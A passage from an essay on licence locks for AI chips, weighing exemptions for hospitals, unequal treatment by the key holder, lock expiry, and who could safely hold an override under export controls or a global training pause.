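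The June order showed why safety-critical users want an exemption. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals had suddenly lost access to Fable. But smugglers would claim to be hospitals too, and software can't reliably tell them apart. Ansari cites programs that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to fool them, but how reliable they are when someone deliberately disguises the training is unknown. Exempting only inspected sites would be safer than relying on software. With a limit of 200 chips a site, someone who wanted 10,000 exempt chips would have to set up 50 fake hospitals and get each past an inspector.

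Governments that import chips would find a lock less insulting if the key holder's own chips had it too, and rivals could hardly agree on a treaty without that condition. But the June text of the Chip Security Act covers only exports, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the US military wouldn't accept a lock that outsiders could use. Even if all chips had the same lock, the key holder could still treat their owners unequally, because each licence is for a particular chip and it can choose which ones to refuse. A public record of every refusal would at least make favouritism visible.

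An expiry date on the lock would limit the damage a later government with other plans could do. At the recent rate of growth, chips that lost their lock after four years would supply less than 4% of Nvidia's total computing power. Losing control of that share would matter little for export enforcement, but it could matter more for a pause. If a chip measured its age in running time, it would not age while stopped, so the lock would last longest for owners whose licences the key holder had refused. The key holder could instead use a separate signing key for each batch of chips and publish it after four years, so that owners could license their own chips.

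Disclosure, outside testing, and notice and appeal win the most acceptance for the least loss of control, and a chip law without them would be hard to defend. They would probably satisfy many American companies, but they would do less to satisfy the French or Chinese government, which would still have to trust others with the decision to order a shutdown.

### Who can have an override

Owners would accept a lock most readily if they could override it. Phone owners tolerate activation locks because they control the locks, which are meant to stop thieves. A licence lock on an AI chip is meant to restrict the owner, or at least some owners, and a smuggler who could override it would do so. A one-off emergency allowance would only postpone the conflict between winning owners' acceptance and enforcing the licence.

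Giving the override to the owner's government makes the lock depend on that government's cooperation. If Malaysia could renew licences for chips on its own soil, Malaysian companies would no longer depend on Washington. The lock would still work against a smuggler who took the chips to China, provided that Malaysian officials noticed and stopped renewing the licences, but not against Malaysia itself or a smuggler with friends in its government.

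A key holder can safely give an override only to parties the lock isn't meant to restrain. Export enforcement leaves many candidates because it targets a few countries and their suppliers. The United States could share control with Malaysia, France or Brazil and still get most of what it wants from the lock. A worldwide pause on training is meant to bind every government and every company with enough chips, so nobody could safely hold an override.
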